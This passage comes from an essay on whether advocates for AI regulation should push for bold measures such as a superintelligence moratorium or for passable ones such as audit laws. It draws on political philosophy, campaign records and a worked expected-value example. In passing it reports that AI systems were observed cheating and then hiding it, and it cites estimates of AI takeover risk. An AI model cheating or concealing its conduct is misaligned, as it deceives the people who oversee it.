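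Philbrook also doubted that anyone could know a proposal's chances of being adopted. A forecaster would need to know what each person who affects the decision values and believes, whether the advice will reach them, and how it would change their mind. A minister's official adviser might know enough. But most advice works less directly, through lectures, articles and conversations, and Philbrook suspected that estimates of its effect would be too inaccurate to be useful.

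An adviser who refuses to estimate each policy's chances and backs the best policy is acting as if all the chances were equal. A rough guess is good enough when one option is far ahead. But suppose a charity could raise the chance of an audit law by 20 percentage points, and a moratorium would be worth fifty times as much as the law. The moratorium is the better project if the charity could raise its chance by more than 0.4 points, and nobody can tell an effect of 0.2 points from one of 0.8. The objection that the chances can't be estimated well enough still holds here, and it should trouble confident pragmatists as much as confident radicals.

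Philbrook added that ideas do not spread like mechanical forces. An idea may go no further than the first person who hears it, or it may become enormously influential, so the apparent influence of the person who voices it is a poor guide to its effect. He doubted that probability had any meaning here, but that goes too far, because a simple mathematical model can describe this kind of spread. Suppose each person who accepts an idea persuades m others on average. If m is below 1, one convert leads to an expected total of 1/(1 − m) believers, counting the first. That total is 10 when m is 0.9 and 100 when m is 0.99. If m is above 1, the idea may still die out early, but it may also keep spreading until few people are left to persuade. The probabilities therefore exist, but nobody can measure m closely enough to work them out.

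The model gives some support to bold proposals, because a small chance that an idea will spread very widely can account for most of its expected effect. It gives the same support to ridiculing those proposals, because ridicule can spread in the same way. Philbrook believed that true ideas have an extra appeal, but his only support for this was that his whole culture believed it.

He next argued that if every adviser weighed a proposal's chances of passing before supporting it, each would wait to see what the others supported, and existing policy would remain in place by default. He joked that an economist who had backed farm-price supports because they were likely to pass could then take a "fearless stand" for setting them at 90% of the official target rather than 95%.

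Philbrook thought this process could end only in support for the status quo. That danger is real, but other results are possible because some people care enough, or have little enough to lose, to speak before they know who will join them. Still, advisers who are silent because their colleagues are silent can stay that way for a long time, and economists have since shown formally how such expectations sustain themselves. As a way out, Philbrook noted that it might be reasonable for a few people to weigh a proposal's chances so long as most others said what they believed.

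He added the moral principle that nobody should follow a rule unless the results would be acceptable if everyone followed it. Taken literally, this would forbid too much. If everyone became a dentist, there would be nothing to eat, yet nobody thinks it wrong to become one. An adviser who calculates expected value already considers what other people are doing. If all her colleagues asked only for small measures, she might do the most good by asking for a large one. The principle adds something only where one adviser would achieve nothing alone and many would have to speak up together.

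Philbrook's last objection was that the method requires dishonesty, because an adviser who thinks one policy is best lets people believe she prefers another. An expected-value calculation can include the damage done if people find out, but this doesn't fully answer Philbrook, who thought a scholar must not hide her views even if nobody would ever find out. Still, the objection applies only to advisers who hide their views. An advocate who tells a committee that she thinks a moratorium is necessary, and that its audit bill is worth passing in the meantime, is being open about both. The economist W. H. Hutt later recommended roughly this. So advocates can work for a passable measure without contradicting Philbrook's argument, provided they don't let anyone think it is all they believe necessary.

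### Unwilling or unable

The philosopher David Estlund has argued at length that people's reluctance to do something does not excuse them from doing it, and this applies to legislators too. Someone who won't do something may still be able to do it. In Estlund's best-known example, from 2008, which Carey quotes, dancing like a chicken in front of your boss is easy, although you will almost certainly never do it.

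Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, proposes that a person is able to do something if she would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. A chance of success is not enough, so someone who might draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack still lacks the ability to draw it. Estlund grants, for the sake of argument, that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do, but people still have many duties that they will never carry out.

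Estlund (2020), in *Precis of Utopophobia*, applies this even to people who cannot bring themselves to act. He describes Bill, who dumps his rubbish because he is too selfish to make himself take it to the kerb. Nobody would accept Bill's selfishness as an excuse. Estlund then imagines a line of people behind Bill, each making the same plea. Their selfishness does not excuse them either, even if the line contains every human being, so an appeal to human nature is no better an excuse than Bill's appeal to his own nature. Like Lawford-Smith, Estlund makes an exception for pathological cases. Wiens (2015) challenged the claim that people can sometimes do what they cannot bring themselves to do, and Estlund (2015) defended it in *Reply to Wiens*.

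If Estlund is right, an advocate who believes a moratorium is needed can truthfully tell a senator that she ought to vote for one, even if she never will. It would be odd for the advocate to treat the senator's reluctance as fixed, since the point of talking to her is to change it.

An advocate can't use this argument to decide what to work on. Estlund himself calls any proposal for new institutions worthless if it ignores how people will actually behave, and says he is defending principles of justice, not practical proposals. Carey points out that a plan that requires you to dance like a chicken will probably fail, even if you could easily do it.

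Estlund also uses a case, borrowed from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, in which doing only part of what is best is worse than doing none of it. Professor Procrastinate has a duty to accept an invitation to review a book and to write the review, but if he accepts, he will never write it. He still ought to do both, but given that he won't write the review, perhaps he ought not to accept. Similarly, a legislature might have a duty to create a licensing agency for AI developers and to pay for its inspectors. If it will never pay for them, the agency might only give the public false reassurance, and an advocate who expects this has a good reason to ask for something else.

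### Soares's argument for speaking bluntly

How willing legislators are to act may depend partly on how advocates talk to them. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (June 2025), Nate Soares argued that people who fear AI should say so plainly, especially if they work in policy. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the non-profit that published the piece and campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence. He argued that listeners notice when a speaker seems ashamed of a belief, and treat it as shameful. They are more likely to take the danger seriously, he said, if the speaker presents it as an obvious threat that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies have acknowledged.

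Soares also thinks that a mild request undermines a claim of extreme danger. If someone says that AI may kill everyone but asks only for annual safety reports, listeners may suspect that she doesn't believe it or wants something else. Soares sees California's SB 1047 as an example, though someone who helped draft it drew the opposite lesson from its veto. Soares also criticizes advocates who fear superintelligence but talk to legislators only about AI-assisted biological weapons, because that subject seems more respectable. He thinks that when they return a year later to say that everyone is about to die, they will have lost some credibility.

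He uses "courage" to mean the content of what people say, not their tone, and he accepts that arrogance can cause a backlash. His favourite example is a dinner with an elected official where he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest suggestion was that future AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that the bigger worry was AI that improves itself and wipes out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

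His main evidence is the early response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares recalls that before publication, he and Yudkowsky asked seven national-security professionals for endorsements. Five strongly praised the book, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. Nearly everyone he and Yudkowsky reached through some slight personal connection also responded well.

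Soares acknowledges much of what this evidence leaves out. Most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and few celebrities replied to unsolicited emails. The authors tried to keep a table of their requests, but it became unmanageable. None of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would do so publicly.

The authors also chose whom to approach, presumably with some idea of who might be sympathetic. Even if the seven had been a random sample, five favourable answers would fit a true rate of strong praise anywhere from about 36% to 92% (a 95% confidence interval). Praising a book also commits an official to much less than voting for a moratorium does. Soares had no comparison group that heard a milder version of the case. A proper test would give similar officials either the blunt or the mild version and compare what they did afterwards.

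The endorsements surprised the friend who had helped draft SB 1047 enough to make them question their own view of the Overton window. But they added that bluntness working in 2025 does not show it would have worked in 2023.

A critic in the discussion that followed said the dinner showed which beliefs officials would accept, but not whether advocates should sound bolder. He doubted that many advocates hid their views out of timidity. He thought that describing the issue to everyone exactly as one sees it was obviously bad advice as a general rule, though it might suit Soares. He believed opinion in Washington had moved almost entirely because AI systems had become more capable. He also asked who would switch from opposing a bill to supporting it because it had become stricter.

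Soares replied that congressional staff had received him well as early as the summer of 2023. In his experience, reports of AI systems cheating and then hiding it had persuaded people at least as much as gains in capability had, and he guessed that blunt advocates deserved much of the credit for bringing such evidence to Congress. He conceded more about stricter bills, recalling that he had thought a bill aimed openly at extinction would be less likely to pass but would improve the debate. He allowed that hindsight might have coloured this memory. If his memory is accurate, the two disagree less about the bill's chances than about how much a failed bill can achieve.

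Another participant said that someone who puts the chance of disaster at 25%, rather than above 90%, cannot honestly tell people that the race is ridiculous and should stop. From that position, a movement to stop AI might make many possible futures much worse. He compared such a movement to the Iranian leftists who argued confidently against the Shah when so much depended on how his regime ended. This reply limits Soares's advice but doesn't refute it, because speaking plainly leads to a demand for a moratorium only if the speaker thinks one is needed. Someone with more moderate fears can be just as plain about a more moderate request.

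### What MIRI and ControlAI ask of governments

MIRI's requests have become more political. In 2023 it adopted the aim of making the major governments more likely to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. MIRI explained that strong regulation now seemed more likely because policymakers and others were discussing extinction more, and more sensibly. MIRI (2025) described its governance work as planning in detail how to halt the development of superintelligence and talking to policymakers about it.

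In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier AI. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) said it was an excellent time for readers to ask their political representatives to voice support for an international halt. Asking for a statement of support is a smaller request than asking for a vote, and a legislator can grant it even when no bill is pending.

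MIRI researchers have also drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would postpone superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, which might take decades. In the July 2026 version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) judge that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but say the political will does not yet exist. They agree with their pragmatic critics about the current odds of adoption, but offer the treaty as a direction for research and policy because they think a detailed plan is useful before anyone is ready to sign it.

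ControlAI, a campaign group with fewer than 15 staff in early 2026, takes its proposals directly to legislators. The group's *Direct Institutional Plan* asks each country to ban the deliberate development of superintelligence and to prohibit capabilities that could lead to it, such as automated AI research. Countries would also license advanced AI development and require companies to show, before running a system, that it will not use forbidden capabilities. Countries that adopt these rules would then press for a treaty.

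ControlAI (2026) thinks ignorance is the main obstacle. It argues that governments will accept the burdens of preventing superintelligence only if they understand the danger, and that most decision-makers have never heard anyone explain it. The group therefore tries to brief as many of them as it can, "without mincing words". It also expects early support to attract more. Its British campaign started with no supporters, but in Canada, Germany and the United States its staff could begin by saying that dozens of British lawmakers had already signed.

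The group says more than 110 British lawmakers had backed its campaign by January 2026, about half of those it had briefed, up from just over a third in the first three months. This is good evidence that talking about extinction does not make legislators lose interest, at least in Britain, but weaker evidence of support for a ban. Lawmakers who accept a meeting are probably more receptive than those who refuse, and the British coalition's shared position is that superintelligence threatens national security. In March 2026 one of the coalition's members proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency, which is much milder than the group's own programme.

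ControlAI asks for more in its Canadian statement. MPs and senators from several parties signed a call for Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit superintelligence, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*. By September 2026, Britain and the United States both had bills to ban superintelligence, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Two of the American bills were still in committee when The Standard described them in *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

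### Whether political will is the bottleneck

In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, argued more broadly for this kind of work. He says companies and governments already know of many useful precautions but do not take them. No law yet requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, although experts have recommended it for years. SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that adopted every good practice already in use somewhere in the industry would have scored 59%.

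Segerie cites estimates by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt to show how much political will might matter. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if companies make roughly their present effort, and at about 7% under a strong international agreement with a slowdown. He later raised the lower figure to about 19%. These are one forecaster's judgements, and Segerie relies on them only for the direction of the effect. A commenter doubted that the known precautions would be enough for more advanced systems. Segerie agreed that they might not be, but said rules on incident reporting and outside evaluation would help people find that out.

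He measures political will by how far each policymaker has moved through four stages: knowing that serious people are worried, being convinced, actively pushing for safety, and pushing for it at some personal sacrifice. By his count, 40 members of Congress have publicly discussed loss of control or AI that matches humans in every area, and about three have reached the last stage. He estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk.

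That estimate matters more to the argument than any of his other figures. If policymakers have never considered the danger, explaining it might change what they support, so their present opposition is a poor guide to what could pass later. More meetings will achieve less if they have already considered it and remain unconvinced. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, reported after the 2026 summit in Delhi that many officials in global policy circles have heard of human-level AI and think that talking about it slightly hurts a person's credibility. Segerie answers that Ball himself changed some minds there. Both are describing the meetings they happened to attend.

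Segerie blames advocates for part of the silence. About ten organisations, most of which had signed an earlier call for international limits on dangerous AI, named no specific risk in their joint submission to an international consultation. They hoped this would gain them access, and feared that officials would stop reading if they saw a risk they didn't believe in. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then sent its own submission naming the risks. Segerie admits that CeSIA had once removed the page about risks from its website, which he now considers a mistake.

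Segerie also searched the 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI and found the word "takeover" in only one. A commenter had an AI model read them all and found that 108, or 7%, raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie accepted the correction, but said that fewer than 1% explicitly discussed extinction or human disempowerment. That lower figure supports his complaint about reticence, though organisations appear readier to discuss the danger than his word search implied.

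He proposes moving people from research to advocacy. The United States has about 3.6 AI governance researchers for every advocate, and he would prefer equal numbers or even three advocates per researcher. He acknowledges that he runs an organisation that would benefit. He cites persuasion experiments in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the most effective methods tested, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. Segerie concludes that policymakers must hear the case many times from independent people, but someone who expects dangerous AI within three years could conclude that persuasion is too slow.

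Some of his critics would rather wait for an accident to persuade people. He replies that people will not recognise a warning unless they already know what it would mean. When Anthropic's Mythos model showed alarming skill at hacking in 2026, the ministerial advisers he met became more interested in cyberattacks but went no further, and some asked whether it was just hype.

Segerie criticises one well-known plan for AI safety for treating political will as "a fixed variable rather than a strategic lever". But even if political will is the bottleneck, that doesn't mean advocates should ask for a moratorium. He thinks it can make sense to be less blunt at a first meeting if a useful recommendation doesn't depend on understanding the catastrophe. He also thinks it matters more that advocates unite behind one demand than which demand they choose. His examples include specific red lines and an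 international agency modelled on the one for atomic energy. An advocate who accepted his whole argument could still spend the year working on an audit law, if she used the meetings to explain the danger and why she thinks audits are not enough.

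## The case for doing both, with a worked choice

An advocate can draft an audit law while telling legislators that audits will not be enough. She takes their present views as given when she decides what to put in this year's bill, and she tries to change those views because she hopes to bring a stronger bill later. This is consistent because what is feasible changes over time. The hard part is dividing her limited time between the two jobs.

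### Duties to expand what is feasible

Gilabert gives this combination a moral basis. Some philosophers respond to the complaint that ambitious ideas of justice are unrealistic by lowering their ideals, which he thinks risks accepting an unjust status quo. Others say that feasibility has no bearing on what justice requires, which gives no guidance on how to achieve it. Gilabert suggests that when a demanding principle conflicts only with soft constraints, people who can't satisfy it today may have a "dynamic duty" to become able to satisfy it later.

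He separates two kinds of judgment. An evaluative judgment ranks outcomes as if all of them were within reach, while a prescriptive judgment is about what someone should do given the obstacles she faces. Suppose someone thinks the fairest economy would give children from poor families an excellent education and also top up the wages of less talented workers. If the wage supplement is out of reach, she should work for the education. But her full ranking is useful because it prepares her to act if the supplement becomes possible and gives her a reason to look for ways to make it possible. An advocate who strikes a moratorium off her list because it cannot pass loses this benefit. She may see little reason, for example, to fund research on inspecting data centres.

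Advocates who give up on the best outcome for now still have a duty to work towards it. Gilabert imagines Celeste, a party leader who is more talented than her likely successor but fears, with good reason, that long tenure will corrupt her. He is torn over whether she should stay, because she could resist corruption if she tried, but ignoring the likelihood that she won't seems irresponsible. If she does step down, he says, she can still get help to strengthen her resolve and work to change party rules so that leaders face less temptation. Similarly, an advocate who leaves the moratorium out of this year's programme can work on whatever made it hopeless. In an earlier article, Gilabert emphasised public deliberation, protest and experiments with institutions as ways for people to gain political power.

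He also distinguishes between whether people can reach an arrangement and whether it would last. President Biden's executive order on AI was easy to issue but also easy to revoke. A moratorium a legislature adopted in a panic might be just as fragile, so work on later feasibility has to include keeping the law in place.

Dynamic duties don't determine how much of a charity's budget should go to the future. They can also become an excuse, since an advocate can describe almost any modest bill as a step towards a better one. A reasonable check is to ask her which obstacle the bill would weaken. A law that trains inspectors passes this check easily, while one that only has companies publish their principles may not.

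### Stating both programmes

Hutt (1971), in *Politically Impossible*, proposed that economists give politicians two sets of recommendations, an approach he called the dual formula. Programme A is "the best you will be able to get away with" given what voters now believe. Programme B is what the economists would recommend if the politicians could "find a convincing way of really explaining the issues" to the electorate.

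Hutt was amending a rule Milton Friedman had stated in 1953. Friedman said economists should prescribe what ought to be done, politics aside, and should not predict what is politically feasible and then recommend it. Hutt thought economists should do both openly. He also thought Friedman had sometimes broken his own rule by defending floating exchange rates and a negative income tax largely because the politically conceivable alternatives were worse.

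Hutt's most useful argument is about advisers who adjust their advice to what they think voters will accept, without saying so. Economists who agree about the best policy may recommend different things because they guess differently about voters. Outsiders then think the experts disagree about economics, and the profession loses the authority that a visible consensus would have given it. AI researchers could easily do the same. If one asks a senator for incident reporting, another for licensing and another for a treaty, the senator cannot tell whether they disagree about the danger or only about what Congress will accept.

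Hutt expected critics to say that economists know little about winning votes. He replied that economists already let political guesses shape their advice, and that they would think harder about those guesses if they had to state them. He added that economists and politicians would usually agree about what was unpopular. Critics might also object that an economist who supplies programme A helps politicians mislead the public. In response, Hutt relied on the Victorian statesman John Morley, who accepted compromise in practice so long as the reformer made the better policy known.

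Hutt put too much weight on ignorance. He assumed that programme B would benefit most voters and that the main problem was explaining it to them, but an AI company may oppose a moratorium because it understands exactly what it would lose. His own examples also show that a programme B needs defending. He believed that economists who blamed unemployment in the 1930s on high wages should have explained how to cut wages, even if they expected voters to refuse. Many people would say the voters had good reason to refuse. A legislator who hears that audits are programme A and a moratorium is programme B can reasonably ask for evidence that either is a good idea.

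Stating both programmes also helps opponents. A lobbyist can tell a wavering senator that the audit bill is the first step towards a ban, and quote the bill's own supporters to prove it. Hiding programme B avoids this only until somebody finds out.

### Going back and forth between the desirable and the feasible

People can agree on the facts and on what would be best and still recommend different policies. Cowen (2007), in *The Importance of Defining the Feasible Set*, gives the example of a classical liberal and a social democrat who agree that a welfare state with wise and benevolent rulers would be better than a small state but harder to achieve. The liberal may still choose the small state because he thinks that wise rulers are very unlikely or that the difficulty should count for more.

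Cowen doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between realistic and utopian proposals. Every proposed reform is a little utopian, since it hasn't happened yet. The dairy lobby could say that abolishing milk price supports is as fanciful as the socialist Charles Fourier's belief that the oceans would turn to lemonade. To reject the lobby's claim without taking Fourier seriously, we have to consider changes to the status quo and still give feasibility some weight.

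Cowen recommends a procedure instead. Each side says how much it thinks feasibility should matter, how feasible it considers its own proposal, and which outcomes it thinks are within reach. They then look for evidence where they disagree. To find out how likely benevolent rulers are, for example, they could study which democracies have had them and whether the same conditions could arise elsewhere. Cowen compares this to an iterative method of calculation, in which each round narrows the disagreement.

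Advocates of a moratorium could apply this procedure to their own proposal. They might start with a worldwide halt, study when governments have let foreigners inspect valuable technology, and conclude that an agreement between two governments is far more likely. They would then have to ask whether that agreement would still reduce the danger enough and, if not, whether an addition that both governments would accept could make it sufficient. Advocates who assess desirability and feasibility only once each never get to these intermediate versions.

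Some of the disagreement will remain after this, because nobody can rerun history to test whether small events change it. Cowen suggests that people who think they do (for example, that Europe would be very different if Hitler had never been born) tend to be more tolerant of utopian ideas, because they think a small effort could achieve a lot.

### Preparing for a policy window

The best chance of passing a law may arrive suddenly. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon studied how American officials took up new health and transport policies, mainly by interviewing people in and around the federal government in the late 1970s. He described three largely independent streams: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists develop, and political events such as elections and changes in public mood. A policy window is a short period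 when an advocate can join the three. Some windows open on schedule, as when a law comes up for renewal, and others follow a disaster.

Officials have little time to invent a proposal once a policy window opens, so they tend to take up one that specialists have already refined and made familiar. Advocates can therefore do useful work in years when nothing can pass. But windows are much easier to identify afterwards than in advance, which makes the idea less useful for planning. An advocate who has waited five years can't tell from the wait alone whether a window will open soon or never.

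In 2025 Transformer, a publication about AI, ran Whittlestone's article *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*. By then the "AI Safety Summit" that Britain hosted in 2023 had become the "AI Action Summit" in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance told the audience he was not there to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone recommended three tasks for advocates. They should try to raise governments' interest by making better arguments to officials and the public. They should also take the present level of interest as fixed and look for policies that reduce AI's risks while serving something governments already want. And they should prepare policies for when interest returns.

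For work within present political limits, she suggested using AI to develop vaccines, which might protect people against AI-engineered pathogens, and planning for AI-assisted cyberattacks on infrastructure such as power grids. She insisted that these policies must really serve both purposes, and warned advocates against introducing safety rules under false pretences.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that governments prepare on a much larger scale. They would avoid heavy regulation for now and build the ability to regulate well later. To do this, they would collect reports from AI companies, protect whistleblowers, test models, help companies protect their secrets from foreign spies and hire far more experts. Recruiting those experts and setting up secure ways of sharing information takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will start too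 late.

The cost would fall mainly on taxpayers. Winter and Bullock say a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to email an agency every few months. They think governments should be willing to spend almost without limit on such measures, because even a 5% chance of helping with the most important invention in history would justify the money. The argument works for money, but they also apply it to political capital, which is much scarcer.

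Winter and Bullock think a treaty against frontier AI development would be bad policy and has no realistic chance of becoming law soon in the United States or Europe. But they tell readers who disagree about its merits to support their measures anyway, "even as you continue to advocate for more ambitious proposals". This is good advice for someone who wants a moratorium, because some of the agencies Winter and Bullock want could supply the inspectors and tested methods it would need.

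The coalition might be awkward, though. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that officials with new powers may look for reasons to use them, and they propose close oversight by elected politicians as a remedy. But a moratorium campaigner hopes the officials will use those powers. If she says so at a hearing, she may lose the support of legislators who backed the measures because they didn't seem to commit the government to anything.

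Advocates who want to preserve future options also have reason to refuse some measures that could pass. In 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, with no federal law to replace them. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock opposed it because Congress probably would not have reversed it or passed a substantial federal law soon afterwards. An advocate offered a weak federal law in exchange for a ban on state laws should weigh the law's benefits against the options the ban would remove.

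In *The Congress that could decide AI*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, applies the idea of a window to the Congress elected in November 2026. He thinks this Congress can protect whistleblowers, question company staff under oath and put money for AI testing into budget bills that a president can hardly veto. But overriding a veto of a strong AI law takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, and he guesses that this many will not vote for it without another shock at least as alarming as those of 2026.

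He concludes that some people should work on today's policy, partly to gain experience and contacts, while many others draft strong legislation for the days after the next shock, when willingness to act might be 10 or 100 times greater. He expects that politicians will then worry less about interfering with companies, that legislators who know little about AI will join the debate, and that the public will want a simple message, which he guesses will be "ban superintelligence". In that case, drafters could do a lot of good by having a text ready that specifies what counts as superintelligence, who checks compliance, and what would have to happen before the ban could end.

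Legislation that advocates draft in advance can go out of date. California's SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying its R1 system. They recommend letting an agency update such definitions, and writing rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs. Even so, someone has to keep revising a bill that may never get a chance to pass.

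### Dividing the work between groups

Whittlestone admits that any one organisation would be unlikely to manage all three of her tasks, and hopes that groups with similar goals will coordinate. Specialising lets people use the skills they already have. Former committee staff know how to amend a bill, campaigners know how to get voters to write letters, and engineers can work out how to inspect a data centre. But without coordination, every group might choose the most respectable job, leaving nobody to say that the respectable measures are too weak.

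Cowen describes something similar, though he means it as a criticism. If people choose what to say by its effects, he writes, the best result might come from having Robert Nozick argue for a minimal state and John Rawls argue for redistribution, with no overall view of which of them is right. That is a defect in a theory of the best policy, but a group of organisations can tolerate it. Cowen's other worry, that choosing words by their effects will often mean saying false things, is more serious for them.

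Organisations can divide the work among themselves and still be honest about which policies they think are needed. A group can spend all its time on audits and still say, when a senator asks, that it thinks licensing is necessary, which would satisfy Philbrook's demand for honesty.

The main objection is that legislators will blame one group for another's demands. A busy legislator may treat everyone worried about AI as one camp, and lobbyists gain by quoting its harshest member. This is easier to believe when groups share donors and hire one another's staff. The officials who brought up "bombing datacenters" in meetings with other advocates had apparently linked the groups in this way. Experiments on radical flanks, the more extreme wings of movements, are better evidence than this example of how often the damage outweighs the help.

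A moderate group can protect itself by publicly rejecting the radical demand. That is easy for people who really do reject it, as Winter and Bullock do. But if the staff privately want a ban, the rejection is a lie, and being found out will hurt the group more than the association would have. Close coordination carries a similar risk. Groups can know what the others are working on and remain separate, but if they agree in advance that one will make an extreme demand so that another looks reasonable, a legislator who learns of it can fairly treat them as one campaign. It is therefore safest to divide the work between people who actually disagree about what is needed.

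### A choice over two sessions

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when it is better to propose the needed measure first. Suppose the needed measure is a licensing system that adds 100 units of safety and has a 2% chance of passing in a session. The passable measure is an audit law that adds 10 units and has a 40% chance. Passing both adds 110 units. An advocate can propose one measure in each of two sessions, and in the second session she proposes whichever then has the higher expected value.

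In a single session, licensing is worth 0.02 × 100 = 2 and the audit law is worth 0.40 × 10 = 4.

If she proposes the audit law first, she expects 4 from the first session. The law has a 40% chance of passing. If it passes, she proposes licensing in the second session and expects 2 more. If it fails, she proposes the audit law again and expects 4. The second session is therefore worth 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2, and the total for both sessions is 7.2.

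If she proposes licensing first, she expects only 2 from the first session. How much she can expect from the second depends on how her first attempt changes the odds.

| Order, and effect of the first attempt | First session | Second session | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit law first | 4 | 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Licensing first, no effect on later chances | 2 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Licensing first, its later chance rises to 10% | 2 | 0.02 × 4 + 0.98 × 10 = 9.88 | 11.9 |
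| Licensing first, its later chance stays at 2% and the audit law's falls to 20% | 2 | 2 | 4.0 |

To find the break-even point, let q be the chance that licensing passes in the second session after failing in the first. Proposing licensing first is as good as proposing the audit law first when

2 + 0.02 × 4 + 0.98 × 100q = 7.2

which gives q ≈ 0.052. The failed attempt has to raise the chance of licensing from 2% to about 5.2%.

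The totals don't show a large difference in risk. An advocate who proposes the audit law first has a 36% chance of ending with no law at all (0.6 × 0.6). If she proposes licensing first and its chance of passing later rises to 10%, she has an 88% chance of ending with no law (0.98 × 0.9). Her higher total comes entirely from an 11.8% chance of getting licensing, compared with 0.8% if she starts with the audit law.

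The example so far assumes she can advance only one measure at a time. If another group can campaign for licensing during the first session while she proposes the audit law, and the campaign raises the later chance of licensing to 10%, the total is 4 + 10 = 14, more than either order gives. Even if the campaign halved the audit law's chance in the first session, the total would be 12. A campaign without a bill may achieve less, however, because it brings no hearings and forces no legislator to take a position. It would have to raise the chance of licensing to about 7.9% to match the 11.9 from proposing licensing first. If its only effect were to halve the audit law's chance in both sessions, the total would fall to 4, matching the worst row of the table.

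### What the answer depends on

The choice depends most on how much advocacy changes the chance of passing the needed measure. An advocate should start with licensing if they think a failed licensing bill would raise the odds to 10%, but with the audit law if they think it would leave the odds unchanged. If they considered the last three rows of the table equally likely, and could tell by the second session which had come true, they would expect 7.3 from proposing licensing first, almost the same as the 7.2 from starting with the audit law.

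Damage to the audit law's chances matters little once licensing has gained support. If proposing licensing halves the audit law's later chance, the break-even point rises only from 5.2% to 5.3%, because an advocate whose licensing bill has a 5.3% chance will not propose the audit law in the second session anyway. The damage is serious when proposing licensing persuades nobody, because she then needs the audit law as a fallback.

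Nobody can measure these chances well. If each licensing bill had a 2% chance of passing, twenty separate attempts would all fail 67% of the time, and with a 5.2% chance they would all fail 34% of the time. No legislature will vote on twenty such bills, and even twenty straight defeats would be weak evidence of whether the chance was above or below the break-even point.

Cowen warns against calculations like this one, which turn feasibility into a probability and multiply it by value, partly because something can be perfectly feasible and still very unlikely. Defining feasibility as the chance of success if someone tries answers that objection, but not his other one, that we have only rough ideas of how feasible things are. The calculation is more useful for locating a disagreement than for settling it, and locating disagreements is what Cowen wanted from debates about feasibility. For example,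 two advocates arguing about realism may discover that one thinks a failed bill raises the odds to 4% and the other thinks 8%.

The benefit of a bold first attempt comes in the second session, which may be too late to prevent the harm. Suppose proposing licensing first raises its later chance of passing to 10%. That beats starting with the audit law only if there is at least about a 30% chance that the second session comes in time. An advocate who expects dangerous AI very soon therefore has less reason to work on changing opinion, unless she thinks the audit law would hardly help.

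Time also affects the value of drafting. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a shock before the second session. After a shock, licensing would have a 20% chance of passing with a finished bill ready and a 5% chance without one. Writing the bill is then worth 0.3 × 0.15 × 100 = 4.5 units, slightly more than a session spent on the audit law. The figure would be lower if someone else would write the bill anyway.

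The value of the partial measure can also reverse the answer. An audit law worth 20 units would raise the break-even chance for licensing from 5.2% to 11.7%. If one session is left, Levin's defender is right to prefer the 2% chance only if the audit law is worth less than 5 units, a twentieth of the value of licensing.

Passing a partial law may also change the chance of passing the full one. If the audit law raised the chance of licensing to 10%, starting with it would be worth 10.4 units. If legislators instead decided that they had dealt with AI, and the chance of licensing fell to zero, starting with the audit law would still be worth 6.4 units, slightly more than proposing licensing first if the proposal changed nobody's mind.

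## When a belief that a policy cannot pass makes itself true

A licensing bill's chance of passing depends partly on how many people think it is worth their time. A senator who expects it to fail will probably spend the month on something else. Donors who hear that she has lost interest will fund other campaigns, and sympathetic organisations will send their lobbyists to other committees. The bill then fails, and everyone who stayed away can say they judged it correctly, even though their work might have given it a fair chance if they had all expected it to have one.

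The name for this pattern comes from *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), an essay by the American sociologist Robert Merton. He imagined a sound bank in 1932 and a false rumour that it could not pay its depositors. The depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, the withdrawals ruin it. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false belief about a situation that leads people to act in ways that make the belief true.

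The outcome then seems to confirm the belief. In Merton's main example, white trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions after the First World War because they thought of them as strikebreakers. Shut out of the unions and of most jobs, thousands of Black workers took the work that employers offered during strikes, and the unionists cited this as proof. As evidence that the exclusion came first, Merton noted that Black strikebreaking almost disappeared in industries where unions later admitted Black members.

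A defeated bill may have failed because most legislators opposed it or because its supporters saw no point in trying, and the vote count looks much the same in both cases.

Merton also mentioned the opposite pattern, the "suicidal prophecy", in which a forecast makes people act in ways that prove it wrong. For example, a report that an AI licensing bill is about to pass might hurt its chances by leading AI companies to hire more lobbyists and the bill's supporters to relax.

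### Beliefs that prove correct

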